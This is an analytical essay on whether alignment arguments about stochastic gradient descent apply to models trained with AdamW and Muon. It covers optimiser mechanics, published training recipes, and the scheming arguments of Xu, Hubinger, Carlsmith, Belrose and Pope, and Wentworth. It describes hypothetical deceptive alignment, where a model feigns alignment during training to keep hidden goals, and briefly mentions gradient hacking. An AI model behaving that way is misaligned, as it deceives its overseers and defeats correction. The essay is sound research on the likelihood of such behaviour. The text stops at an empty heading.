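# Do alignment arguments about stochastic gradient descent apply to models trained with Adam and Muon?

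## The optimisers used to train large models, and how they differ from SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a neural network by adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, in many small steps, each computed from a small random sample of the training data. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often use properties of SGD to predict how a trained model will tend to behave. Some argue that the random sampling pushes training towards a particular kind of solution. Others argue that SGD tends to find simple functions, or that it makes the most useful change first.

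Most large models whose developers publish their methods were trained with optimisers other than SGD, mainly AdamW and Muon. These optimisers are related to SGD and share some of its properties. Whether an argument about SGD also applies to them depends on which of its properties the argument relies on, so this section starts with what each optimiser does in a single step.

### Loss, gradient, curvature and implicit bias

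Training needs a loss, a single number for how badly the network does on some data. For a language model, the usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a small enough step the opposite way lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over trillions of tokens at every step would take far too much computation, so developers use the gradient on a random batch of examples. This differs from the gradient on all the data by an error called gradient noise. The learning rate, η, scales the length of each step.

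The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature. For example, the loss ½(100x² + y²), with parameters x and y, has a Hessian with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it curves a hundred times more strongly along x than along y. Sharpness is any single-number summary of the Hessian, such as its largest eigenvalue (here 100) or its trace (here 101). Curvature matters for training because a learning rate that suits y may overshoot badly along x.

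A network with billions of parameters can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the data alone do not determine which one training reaches. Implicit bias is the tendency of an optimiser to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is ½(2a + b − 5)², so every point on the line 2a + b = 5 fits perfectly. The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent from (0, 0) travels along that direction and stops at a = 2, b = 1, the point on the line nearest to the start. A different update rule can reach a different point on the line from the same start.

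### The update rules

Write w for the parameters and g for the gradient on the current batch. The rule for SGD is

w ← w − η·g

SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a parameter with a gradient of 1 moves a thousand times as far as one with a gradient of 0.001.

SGD with momentum steps along a fading sum of past gradients instead of the latest one:

m ← μ·m + g
w ← w − η·m

The number μ is slightly less than 1. Components of the gradient that keep the same sign from batch to batch build up in m, to as much as 1/(1 − μ) times their size in a single gradient (20 times for μ = 0.95), while components that keep changing sign largely cancel.

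Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²
w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. At step t, m̂ is m/(1 − β1ᵗ) and v̂ is v/(1 − β2ᵗ). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. β1 and β2 set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a memory of roughly 10 steps, 0.95 to 20 and 0.999 to 1,000.

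Adam differs from SGD in dividing by √v̂. A parameter whose gradient is always 1 and a parameter whose gradient is always 0.001 both move by about η per step, because Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size. A parameter whose gradient alternates between +1 and −1 has a typical gradient size of 1 but an average gradient near zero, so with β1 = 0.9 it moves by only about a twentieth of η. Adam's step size therefore depends on how consistent a gradient is, and hardly at all on how large it is. On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the absolute value of g, so every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by almost exactly η, up or down depending on the gradient's sign. Theorists often study this "sign form" of Adam in place of the full rule.

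In the example with solutions on the line 2a + b = 5, the gradient for a is always twice the gradient for b. Adam's division removes that ratio, so from (0, 0) Adam moves along (1, 1) and ends at a = b = 5/3. This solution fits the data as perfectly as the one SGD finds, but it is a different solution, even though the data and loss are the same.

AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in 2017, adds weight decay as a separate term:

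w ← w − η·( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λ·w )

AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient-based update, so at each step every weight loses a fraction ηλ of its value, whatever the gradient is. Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Adding λw to the gradient inside Adam instead would also divide the decay by √v̂, the root of the running average of squared gradients, so weights with large gradients would decay less.

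Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on whole weight matrices. Most parameters of a language model sit in such matrices, each of which turns one vector of activations into another. Any matrix M has a singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ: the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ are the factors by which M stretches each input direction on its way to its output direction. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give the idealised rule. Muon accumulates momentum as above, decomposes the result, and discards Σ:

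M ← μ·M + G
W ← W − η·U·Vᵀ

The step keeps the directions in the momentum matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1.

An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow, so implementations approximate UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication called Newton–Schulz iterations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's current model family, describes one version. This version first scales M so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces M with aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M. Each round leaves U and V unchanged and changes every singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. The first eight rounds use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which raise small singular values quickly but do not make them settle at 1 (a singular value of exactly 1 would drop to about 0.70). Two final rounds with 2, −1.5 and 0.5 bring the values to 1, which those coefficients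 leave unchanged.

Adam and Muon both, in effect, multiply the averaged gradient by a matrix, called a preconditioner, before each step. Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, with one entry 1/(√v̂ + ε) for each parameter. Muon's is (MMᵀ)^(−½) when the momentum matrix M has full row rank, and it mixes the rows of M. In plain SGD, the preconditioner is the identity matrix, which has no effect.

### One gradient, three different steps

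Suppose the gradient of a 2×2 weight matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and there is no momentum or weight decay. SGD steps against the gradient itself. The sign form of Adam keeps only the signs of the entries, which are all positive, so it steps against the matrix of all ones. Muon sets the gradient's singular values to 1 and keeps its singular directions. The gradient maps (1, 1) to (4, 4) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2, and it leaves both directions unchanged. Setting both values to 1 gives the identity matrix, so Muon steps against the identity.

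| Optimiser | Step direction (rows) | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam, sign form | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

We can read (1, 1) as what the two inputs have in common and (1, −1) as the difference between them. SGD changes the network's response to both, but changes the response to the common part twice as much. Muon changes both equally. The sign form of Adam does not change the response to the difference on this step, even though the gradient in that direction is half as large as in the common direction. Adam evens out the gradient's individual entries, and this example shows that doing so can make the singular values more unequal. The common description of Adam as "evening out" the gradient is therefore true of the entries but not always of the singular values.

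Adam's step also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we use (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to unit length, as the axes for the same layer, the gradient has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 2). Its signs form the identity matrix, so the sign step matches Muon's. SGD and Muon take the same step in both coordinate systems. A theorem about SGD that relies on this rotation invariance might therefore extend to Muon, but its assumption is false for Adam.

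All three steps lower the loss if they are short enough. The sign step has a cosine of 0.89 with SGD's step, and Muon's step has a cosine of 0.95, so both point mostly in the same direction as SGD's. The three differ because each is the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given length, but each measures length differently.

### What developers report using

For years, Adam was the default optimiser for deep networks, and Dragutinović and colleagues describe Muon as one of the new defaults. The most complete public training recipes come from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

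*DeepSeek-V4* describes two models, Flash and Pro. DeepSeek trained most modules with Muon and used AdamW for the embedding module (which turns tokens into vectors), the prediction head, the weights of the normalisation layers, and some biases and gating factors. A model "trained with Muon" is therefore trained with two optimisers at once. The AdamW part uses β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻²⁰, which is so small that it rarely affects the updates. The Muon part uses momentum of 0.95 with the Nesterov variant, which gives the latest gradient some extra weight. DeepSeek also rescales each Muon update so that the root mean square of its entries is 0.18, close to the typical size of an AdamW update, which allows it to use one learning rate for both optimisers.

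The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with a variant of Muon called MuonClip. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), plain Muon had a stability problem at scale. In a trial run of a 53-billion-parameter model, the attention logits (the scores that decide how much one token draws on another) soon passed 1,000. After each step, MuonClip checks whether the largest logit of any attention head exceeds 100. If it does, the optimiser shrinks that head's query and key weights, whose product gives the logits, just enough to bring the largest logit back to 100. This correction does not come from the gradient of the loss. DeepSeek-V4 does not use it, because its architecture normalises queries and keys directly.

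| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (active per token) | 284 billion (13 billion) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Main optimiser | Muon | Muon | MuonClip |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest batch, in tokens | 75.5 million | 94.4 million | 67 million |
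| Peak learning rate | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rate after the main decay | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The batches are very large. For most of its training, Kimi K2 used sequences of 4,096 tokens, with about 16,000 sequences in each batch, and the whole run took only about 230,000 steps. DeepSeek started with small batches, raised them to the sizes in the table, and kept them there for most of the run.

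In all three cases, the learning rate rises linearly during a short warm-up (500 steps for Kimi K2, 2,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash), stays at its peak for a long stretch, and decays along a cosine curve near the end. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on another 460 billion tokens while lowering the rate further, to 7 × 10⁻⁶. The schedule matters more here than it would with SGD, whose steps shrink by themselves as the gradient shrinks. Muon discards the size of the gradient and Adam mostly does, so how far the weights move late in training depends largely on the schedule. Weight decay is slow by comparison. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, each step removes one part in 50,000 of every weight, but the effect adds up over a few hundred thousand steps. Plain SGD lacks this pull towards small weights.

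Newer models have moved away from standard Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon separately to each attention head's part of the query and key matrices, so that each head has its own preconditioner, and reports better results than with one preconditioner for all heads. If each row of the 2×2 example belonged to its own head, the step would have the rows (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95) instead of being the identity. The announcement of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) names a similar "Per-Head Muon" but gives no learning rate, batch size or weight decay. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Rots, 2026), a third party's attempt to rebuild the model from that report, lists a cosine schedule with a warm-up over the first 1% of training, but this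 is second-hand evidence.

Much less is known about the closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed which optimiser they use to train their current flagship models, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the training method. Dragutinović and colleagues can cite only "speculations" that companies use Muon for their language models. Anyone who applies an argument to these models has to check whether it holds for both AdamW and Muon, and even then the developer may be using an unpublished optimiser.

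The optimiser can also change between stages of training. Moonshot used Muon again to fine-tune Kimi K2 on examples of good answers. *Kimi K2* recommends that others do the same, because in earlier experiments models pre-trained with Muon did best when they were also fine-tuned with it. An argument about dispositions that arise in fine-tuning should be based on the optimiser used in that stage.

Experiments in research papers often use settings far from any of these. In *Musec* (2026), which proposes a modification of Muon, the final batches range from 393,000 to about a million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch is about 90 times the largest of them. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) includes an image experiment in which Adam has β2 = 0.999, a memory fifty times as long as in DeepSeek's setting. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), the best peak learning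 rates for Muon were 5 × 10⁻³ and 4 × 10⁻³ on two models of at most half a billion parameters, at least 20 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. They were also higher than the best rates for AdamW on the same models, even though the experiments matched the size of the two optimisers' updates, as DeepSeek does. A small experiment's result for Adam or Muon may therefore be due to its particular batch size, memory or learning rate.

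### When "SGD" is a harmless shorthand

Writers on alignment still call all of these methods "SGD". This is understandable, because each optimiser draws a random batch, computes the gradient of the loss on it, and takes a small step meant to lower the loss, and "SGD" is the oldest name for that loop. The habit also comes from theoretical work, since the simplest rule is the easiest to prove things about. Even theorems about Muon tend to cover a simplified version. Dragutinović and colleagues prove theirs for Muon without momentum and with an exact decomposition, and use the full optimiser only in their experiments.

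The shorthand does no harm where an argument relies only on that common loop. For example, two models with identical outputs on every training example have the same training loss, so the loss alone cannot favour one over the other. This holds under any optimiser, although weight decay may still favour one of the two because it acts on the weights directly. It is about as safe to claim that training improves a network by small local changes, without searching distant alternatives.

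Other claims sound equally general but depend on the optimiser. The claim that a weight with no effect on the loss does not change is true for plain SGD. Under AdamW, weight decay shrinks such a weight a little at every step. Under Muon, it can move substantially. If the gradient matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), the bottom-right weight has a gradient of exactly zero, yet Muon's step direction has the rows (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45), so that weight moves half as far as its neighbours in the same row and column. The claim that the pressure on a weight is proportional to its effect on the loss is even less accurate under Adam, because Adam's denominator is designed to remove that proportionality.

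A reader can test whether an alignment argument about SGD applies to a particular model by replacing the SGD update, wherever the argument relies on it, with the rule that trained the model, including its preconditioner, weight decay, batch size and schedule, and then checking whether the conclusion still follows.

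## Which feature of SGD each alignment argument relies on

Most alignment arguments that mention SGD are about scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power or keep one's own goals later. Older texts call this deceptive alignment. A scheming model and a model that wants what its developers want may give identical answers on every training example. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger concludes that predicting which one will emerge has to rely on the implicit bias of training. He illustrates the problem with an image classifier trained only on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. Colour and shape separate the classes equally well in training, but swapping the colours afterwards shows that the classifier learned colour.

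Writers disagree about what the bias is, and many attribute it to SGD in a single sentence. Readers have to find that sentence before they can tell whether the argument applies to AdamW or Muon.

### Arguments about the path that training takes

Mark Xu made the case in 2020 that SGD systematically favours deceptive models. He starts with a model that already pursues some goal, a rough proxy for the one that training rewards, and he assumes that the rewarded goal is fairly complicated. His argument runs roughly as follows:

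1. At every step, SGD makes the small change that improves the model's performance most.
2. Correcting the model's goal brings diminishing returns. Once the proxy agrees with the intended goal in 99% of cases, a further correction is worth 99% less.
3. Learning about the world keeps paying. A model that predicts text will also learn about SGD and about training, because some of the text is about them.
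4. A model that understands its training, and cares about what happens afterwards, serves its own goal best by playing along. Its performance then no longer depends on what that goal is, and training stops correcting it.
5. So training will probably produce a deceptive model before it produces an aligned one.

Only the first premise relies on SGD, because it makes a claim about the direction of each update. The rest of the argument concerns which improvements are available and when. Xu considers training on adversarial examples where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, so that correcting the model's goal would still improve its performance. He doubts that this helps, because a deceptive model that understands the intended goal well also does well on those examples.

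Hubinger develops a similar argument for a world of high path dependence, where the final model depends heavily on the order in which it learned things. He suggests we may live in such a world because, when the language model BERT was fine-tuned repeatedly on the same data, some runs generalised very differently from others. He assumes training so demanding that only a model that fully understands the developers' intentions does well. Three kinds of model could meet that standard, which he explains with Buck Shlegeris's analogy of people who follow the Bible. An internally aligned model is like Jesus, who shares God's values, a corrigibly aligned model is like Martin Luther, who wants to find out what the Bible asks and do it, and a deceptively aligned model is like Blaise Pascal, who follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

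For each kind, Hubinger asks how many changes training must make to produce it and how much each change improves performance. He asks because, he says, gradient descent "is going to be pushing us along the steepest paths".

Internal alignment requires the model to develop near-perfect proxies before it learns about its own training. He thinks this order is unlikely, since most of the early gains on a hard task come from understanding the world. Corrigible alignment requires training to replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own concept of what the developers want, and getting the pointer exactly right takes many steps. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if it sees a human first. Deceptive alignment requires only a longer time horizon. A model that wanted gold coins in this episode comes to want them forever, and the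 planning ability it already has then leads it to deceive.

This argument depends on the direction of the update and on the order of learning, because the model has to learn about the world before it acquires good proxies. Hubinger acknowledges that his three paths are not exhaustive, and he expects deception to be less likely in pure language-model pre-training, where the goal of predicting text is simple enough to learn exactly. He also notes that once a deceptive model's goals stop affecting its performance, gradient descent no longer changes them, except through regularisation, which includes weight decay. The argument's weakest step may be unrelated to optimisers. Hubinger asserts that lengthening a goal's horizon is a short and simple modification of a network, but he does not measure how much the weights would have to change.

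### Arguments about the model that training ends with

Hubinger also considers a world of low path dependence, where similar training runs converge on nearly the same solution regardless of what happens early on. He leaned slightly towards this view in 2022, partly because of grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic seems to learn nothing general for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. In this world, he suggests, training with SGD can reach the whole set of lowest-loss solutions, and "then it just picks the one that's the simplest".

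Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm. He divides a model into a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. The first two have to be much the same in every model that performs well, so he compares the lengths of the goals. An internally aligned model has to contain a full description of the training objective, and a corrigibly aligned one a full description of the right pointer. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the one with the shortest description. If the bias halves a solution's probability for every extra bit of code, a model whose goal is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. Hubinger notes that a bias towards fast computation would count against deceptive models, because they have to work out each time that they should act as if they were aligned.

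*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two things that "selecting for simplicity" could mean. Simplicity might contribute to reward, because a goal that takes up fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, and the model scores higher. Or simplicity might be an extra criterion, so that SGD is "selecting both for high reward, and for some other properties". Carlsmith suspects that the distinction may not matter in the end, and Hubinger told him that the two are dual perspectives on one question. But the distinction matters a good deal when the optimiser changes. The first version needs only a training process that finds better-performing models, which AdamW and Muon do as well as SGD. The second needs a separate bias towards simplicity, and the source of that bias has to be explained.

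Carlsmith finds the version about reward more convincing, but he doubts that the saving is large. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 of them. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. The saving must be smaller than that, because a schemer also has to represent honesty in order to fake it. The models differ only in how many parameters they need to make one represented concept the goal instead of another. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average to point to one. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves about 50 parameters.

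Carlsmith measures the saving as a share of the model's capacity. This is the right measure of its contribution to reward, where 50 parameters in a trillion are surely negligible. But the saving might matter if simplicity is an extra criterion, separate from reward. Under a bias that halves a solution's probability for every extra bit, a difference of 50 bits changes the probability by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Because a share of capacity doesn't capture this effect on prior probability, Carlsmith's estimate does not refute Hubinger's form of the argument.

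He has two other objections that do bear on it. First, scheming takes extra reasoning about when to play along and when to defect, which may need its own parameters. Second, a bias strong enough to produce schemers because their goals are short should produce the shortest possible long-term goal. If that goal were "maximise hydrogen", we should expect hydrogen-maximisers even from training entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of that prediction, and it is hard to see how a defender of the argument could avoid it.

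The counting argument does not rely on simplicity. In Carlsmith's strict version, a model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training without scheming. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since every such goal gives it a reason to do well in training. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and "other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer".

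The last step works only if training resembles a random draw in which every high-scoring model has about the same chance. Carlsmith does not think anyone has justified that assumption. He also imagines a case in which there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, but each training step at least halves the set of goals still in play. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the imbalance. For comparison, Kimi K2's pre-training took about 230,000 steps. Carlsmith admits that he invented the numbers in his example, which shows only that a training process could be strong enough to overcome a lopsided count.

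### The overfitting objection and Carlsmith's reply

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the counting argument with a parody. The parody concludes that SGD should produce networks that memorise their training data, because there are more ways to memorise than to generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises can do almost anything on new inputs. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. It generalised, even though nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers on the rest.

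Networks can also represent the bad functions, so training avoids them for some other reason. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to near-perfect accuracy on the training set and chance accuracy on new data, and found that these networks were close to the good ones in parameter space. Belrose and Pope conclude that "SGD is not doing anything like sampling uniformly at random" from the functions that fit the training data.

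They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any, and which gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. They also deny that a network has a separate slot for goals whose possible contents one could count, because training a whole network for its task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. A preference for simple functions plays only a small part in their argument. They mention that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

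The parody does not depend on SGD, whatever its wording. Its factual premise is that trained networks generalise, which users of language models trained with AdamW or Muon can see. The remark about low-frequency functions claims a specific bias, so a reader would have to check it for each optimiser.

Several commenters on the essay replied that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Simple functions correspond to many more weight settings than complicated ones do, so counting weight settings predicts that networks will generalise. On this view, counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same argument, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value and so has more versions. Counting weight settings still leaves open whether schemers or non-schemers fill more of the space. One commenter argued that unwanted generalisations far outweigh wanted ones under any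 reasonable weighting. Another cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on a game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The trained agent had learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of training episodes fixed this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. The result is encouraging about ordinary mistaken goals but is weaker evidence about scheming, since an agent in a simple game does not represent the fact that it is in training.

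Carlsmith prefers a looser argument, called the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight "absent some strong additional story about why training won't select a schemer". Carlsmith describes this argument as "unprincipled and informal".

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith stressed that his counting argument is meant to be agnostic about SGD's biases. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Learning that Bob played golf last week would change little, even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Learning that he loves Mexican food would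 change a lot. Similarly, Carlsmith says, real evidence that SGD's biases disfavour schemers could quickly outweigh the count. The fact that networks avoid overfitting is such evidence only if someone can name the property that SGD favours and show that schemers lack it.

An argument from ignorance of this kind cannot fail merely because the optimiser changed. With Muon in place of SGD, there are still many ways to end up a schemer and still no strong account of why training would avoid them. SGD theory doesn't strengthen the argument either. A proof that SGD's noise favours long-term goals would support a different argument, one that relies on a specific bias, and that argument would have to be shown to hold for the new optimiser. The choice of optimiser matters to the hazy argument only indirectly. If someone showed that plain SGD avoids schemers by a mechanism that Muon lacks, the hazy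 argument would no longer apply to models trained with SGD but would still apply to models trained with Muon.

### Drift towards low noise

None of the arguments so far depends on the randomness of the batches. In *SGD's Bias* (2021), John Wentworth derives a bias from that randomness alone. He starts from the premise that "SGD's path is approximately-Brownian, with location-dependent noise". Each step averages the gradients of independently drawn examples, so several steps together move the parameters down the slope of the loss and add a roughly normal random displacement, whose size depends on the parameters' current values.

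A grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side behaves similarly. In the warm part the molecules kick it about and it soon leaves, while in the cool part it lingers, so over time it tends to end up in the cool part. In the same way, SGD acquires a second drift besides the one down the loss:

drift = −(η / 2n) · ∇·Var(g)

Here η is the learning rate, Var(g) is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and ∇· is the divergence, which measures how that matrix changes as the parameters change. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the drift points in the direction in which the noise weakens fastest, toward parameters where the gradients of different examples are more similar. The drift is also inversely proportional to the batch size, so at the same learning rate and parameters, a batch of 16,000 examples produces one five-hundredth of the drift that a batch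 of 32 does.

Steven Byrnes objected that uneven diffusion does not always cause drift. For example, air moves slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, yet it does not become denser there. Wentworth answered with a random walk along a row of states. If the walker leaves one state twice as often as its neighbour, and is equally likely to go left or right, it spends half as much time in that state as in the neighbour. The two agreed that it matters whether the strength of a random step depends on where it starts or where it ends. SGD computes its gradient at the point it is about to leave, so its steps depend on where they start, as in Wentworth's model. His reply therefore seems sound for plain SGD.

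It is much less clear what a drift towards low noise would mean for alignment. Wentworth suspects that it favours networks whose modular structure mirrors that of their environment, but says he has little theory or evidence for this. A commenter, Adam Shimi, raised the possibility of gradient hacking, in which a model influences how training changes it. In one strong form, the model would make the gradient nearly the same for every example. Noise would then be low, so SGD might drift towards this state.

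Wentworth distinguishes the drift he describes from the better-known idea that SGD finds flat minima, where the loss curves only gently. He understands the preference for flat minima to come more from step size, because gradient descent converges badly where the curvature is high, and noise then helps it escape. He adds that flat basins fill more of parameter space, so training is more likely to start in one or reach one by chance. A claim that "SGD prefers flat minima" may therefore rely on noise, step size or volume, and a new optimiser could affect each differently.

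### Degenerate solutions

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes the idea of volume exact. For example, if two one-parameter models have losses w² and w⁴, the loss stays below 0.0001 for w between −0.01 and 0.01 in the first model, and between −0.1 and 0.1 in the second, a range ten times as wide. In general, the volume of parameters with loss below ε shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, where λ, the learning coefficient, is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. A low coefficient means a degenerate solution, where many parameter changes hardly affect the loss.

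The learning coefficient is a finer measure than sharpness. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at their minimum, so the Hessian does not distinguish them, but their learning coefficients are ¼ and ⅙. Jesse Hoogland therefore writes in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* that generalisation "is not just a question of broad basins".

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, turn the theory into an argument about alignment. They compare a region U around a simple but misaligned solution with a region V around a complex, aligned one. A Bayesian who starts with a prior over the parameters and updates on n examples will, for large n, assign log-odds of approximately

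log [p(U) / p(V)] ≈ (λ_V − λ_U) · log n − n · (L_U − L_V)

where L is the average loss at each solution. Suppose V has the higher coefficient by 10 and the lower loss by 0.01. The log-odds are then about +59 at n = 1,000, which favours the misaligned solution overwhelmingly, and about −8 at n = 10,000. If the two losses are equal, the second term vanishes and the simpler solution stays ahead however much data arrives. A schemer that imitates an aligned model perfectly in training would be a case of equal loss. Nothing in the theory guarantees that the schemer is the simpler of the two, and the paper makes the misaligned solution simpler by assumption.

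All of this concerns Bayesian updating, and its link to SGD is what Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call "the hypothesis that SGD finds parameters that are preferred by the posterior". They grant that SGD does not always do so in practice. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post on the same question, describes SGD and Bayesian inference as "fundamentally different learning algorithms" that correspond approximately under restrictive assumptions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker partly connect the two in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material and find that if SGD settles locally, it settles into a modified Bayesian posterior that accounts for which regions it can reach. Their result is for plain SGD with reasonable settings, so it does not by itself cover AdamW or Muon.

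### What "biased towards simplicity" can mean

In an earlier post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger discusses double descent, in which networks' error on new data can rise near the size at which they can just fit the training set, then fall again as they grow larger. He reasons that the larger networks must fit SGD's biases better, and that if "SGD's inductive biases are approximately simplicity", they must be simpler. He says he does not mean that they have fewer parameters.

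A commenter on the post proposed dropping the word "simple" because people use it both for smooth functions and for functions with a short description. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but is not smooth. Penalising large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, whereas storing the weights at lower precision shortens the description without making the network smoother.

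At least six meanings occur in the arguments above or close to them:

- The algorithm takes little code to write down, as in Hubinger's case for low path dependence. Carlsmith points out that the length depends on the programming language.
- The algorithm takes up few of the network's parameters, which is the sense Carlsmith prefers.
- The function varies slowly with its input, as in Belrose and Pope's remark about low frequencies.
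- The solution fills much of parameter space, as in singular learning theory.
- The network learns the pattern early, as small language models learn pairs of adjacent words before longer patterns.
- The weights are small, or the weight matrices have low rank.

Carlsmith also warns of a use of "simpler" that he calls trivial, where it just means "more probable beforehand". In that sense training favours simple models by definition, so we can't conclude anything about schemers from this.

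The common error is to use evidence about one of these meanings of simplicity to support a claim about another. Even if networks prefer slowly varying functions and a schemer's goal takes little code, it doesn't follow that training favours schemers. The two meanings support opposite conclusions here. Hubinger thinks simplicity favours schemers because their goals can be short, while Belrose and Pope think it disfavours them because their behaviour has to change abruptly.

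Changing the optimiser can also make a solution simpler in one of these senses and less simple in another. In the earlier example with solutions on the line 2a + b = 5, SGD finds (2, 1) and Adam finds (5/3, 5/3). SGD's solution is simpler if simple means having small weights, since its length is 2.24 against 2.36. Adam's is arguably simpler if simple means quick to describe, since it repeats a single number.

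### The arguments sorted by what they need

| Argument | What SGD is supposed to do | Feature needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | Make the most useful small change at each step | Direction of the update, order of learning |
| Hubinger, high path dependence | Follow the steepest path | Direction of the update, order of learning |
| Hubinger, low path dependence | Pick the simplest lowest-loss solution | Share of parameter space, or another bias towards short code |
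| Carlsmith, simplicity as a contributor to reward | Find models that score higher | None specific to SGD |
| Carlsmith, simplicity as an extra criterion | Favour simple models at equal reward | Share of parameter space, or another named bias |
| Strict counting argument | Pick among high-scoring models roughly at random | Share of parameter space, equal for each model counted |
| Hazy counting argument | Nothing in particular | None |
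| Belrose and Pope, overfitting parody | Produce networks that generalise | None specific to SGD |
| Belrose and Pope, low frequencies | Favour slowly varying functions | Order of learning or share of parameter space |
| Wentworth | Drift to where gradients agree | Noise |
| Flat minima | Avoid or leave sharp minima | Flatness, by way of noise, step size or volume |
| Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues | Find what a Bayesian posterior favours | Share of parameter space |

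The arguments listed under share of parameter space also rely on a second premise, that training reaches solutions in proportion to that share. The share itself depends on the architecture, the loss and the data, not on the optimiser, but the second premise could hold for SGD and fail for Muon. Wentworth touches on this when he calls the hypothesis that SGD has a built-in bias towards simple models "essentially the opposite" of the picture he associates with Mingard and colleagues. Their experiments compare the functions that training finds with those that random weights produce. If their picture is right, simplicity comes mostly from the network and its random starting weights, and the choice of optimiser matters little. If the bias comes from SGD itself, an argument that relies on it has to be made again for each new optimiser.

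## Checking arguments about which change training makes first

Xu, in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, and Hubinger, in his case for high path dependence, assume that training makes whichever small change improves the model most. The assumption has to limit the size of the change because doubling a helpful change usually makes it more helpful. Comparing two changes therefore requires a measure of their size, and SGD, Adam and Muon correspond to different measures.

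### How each optimiser measures the size of a change

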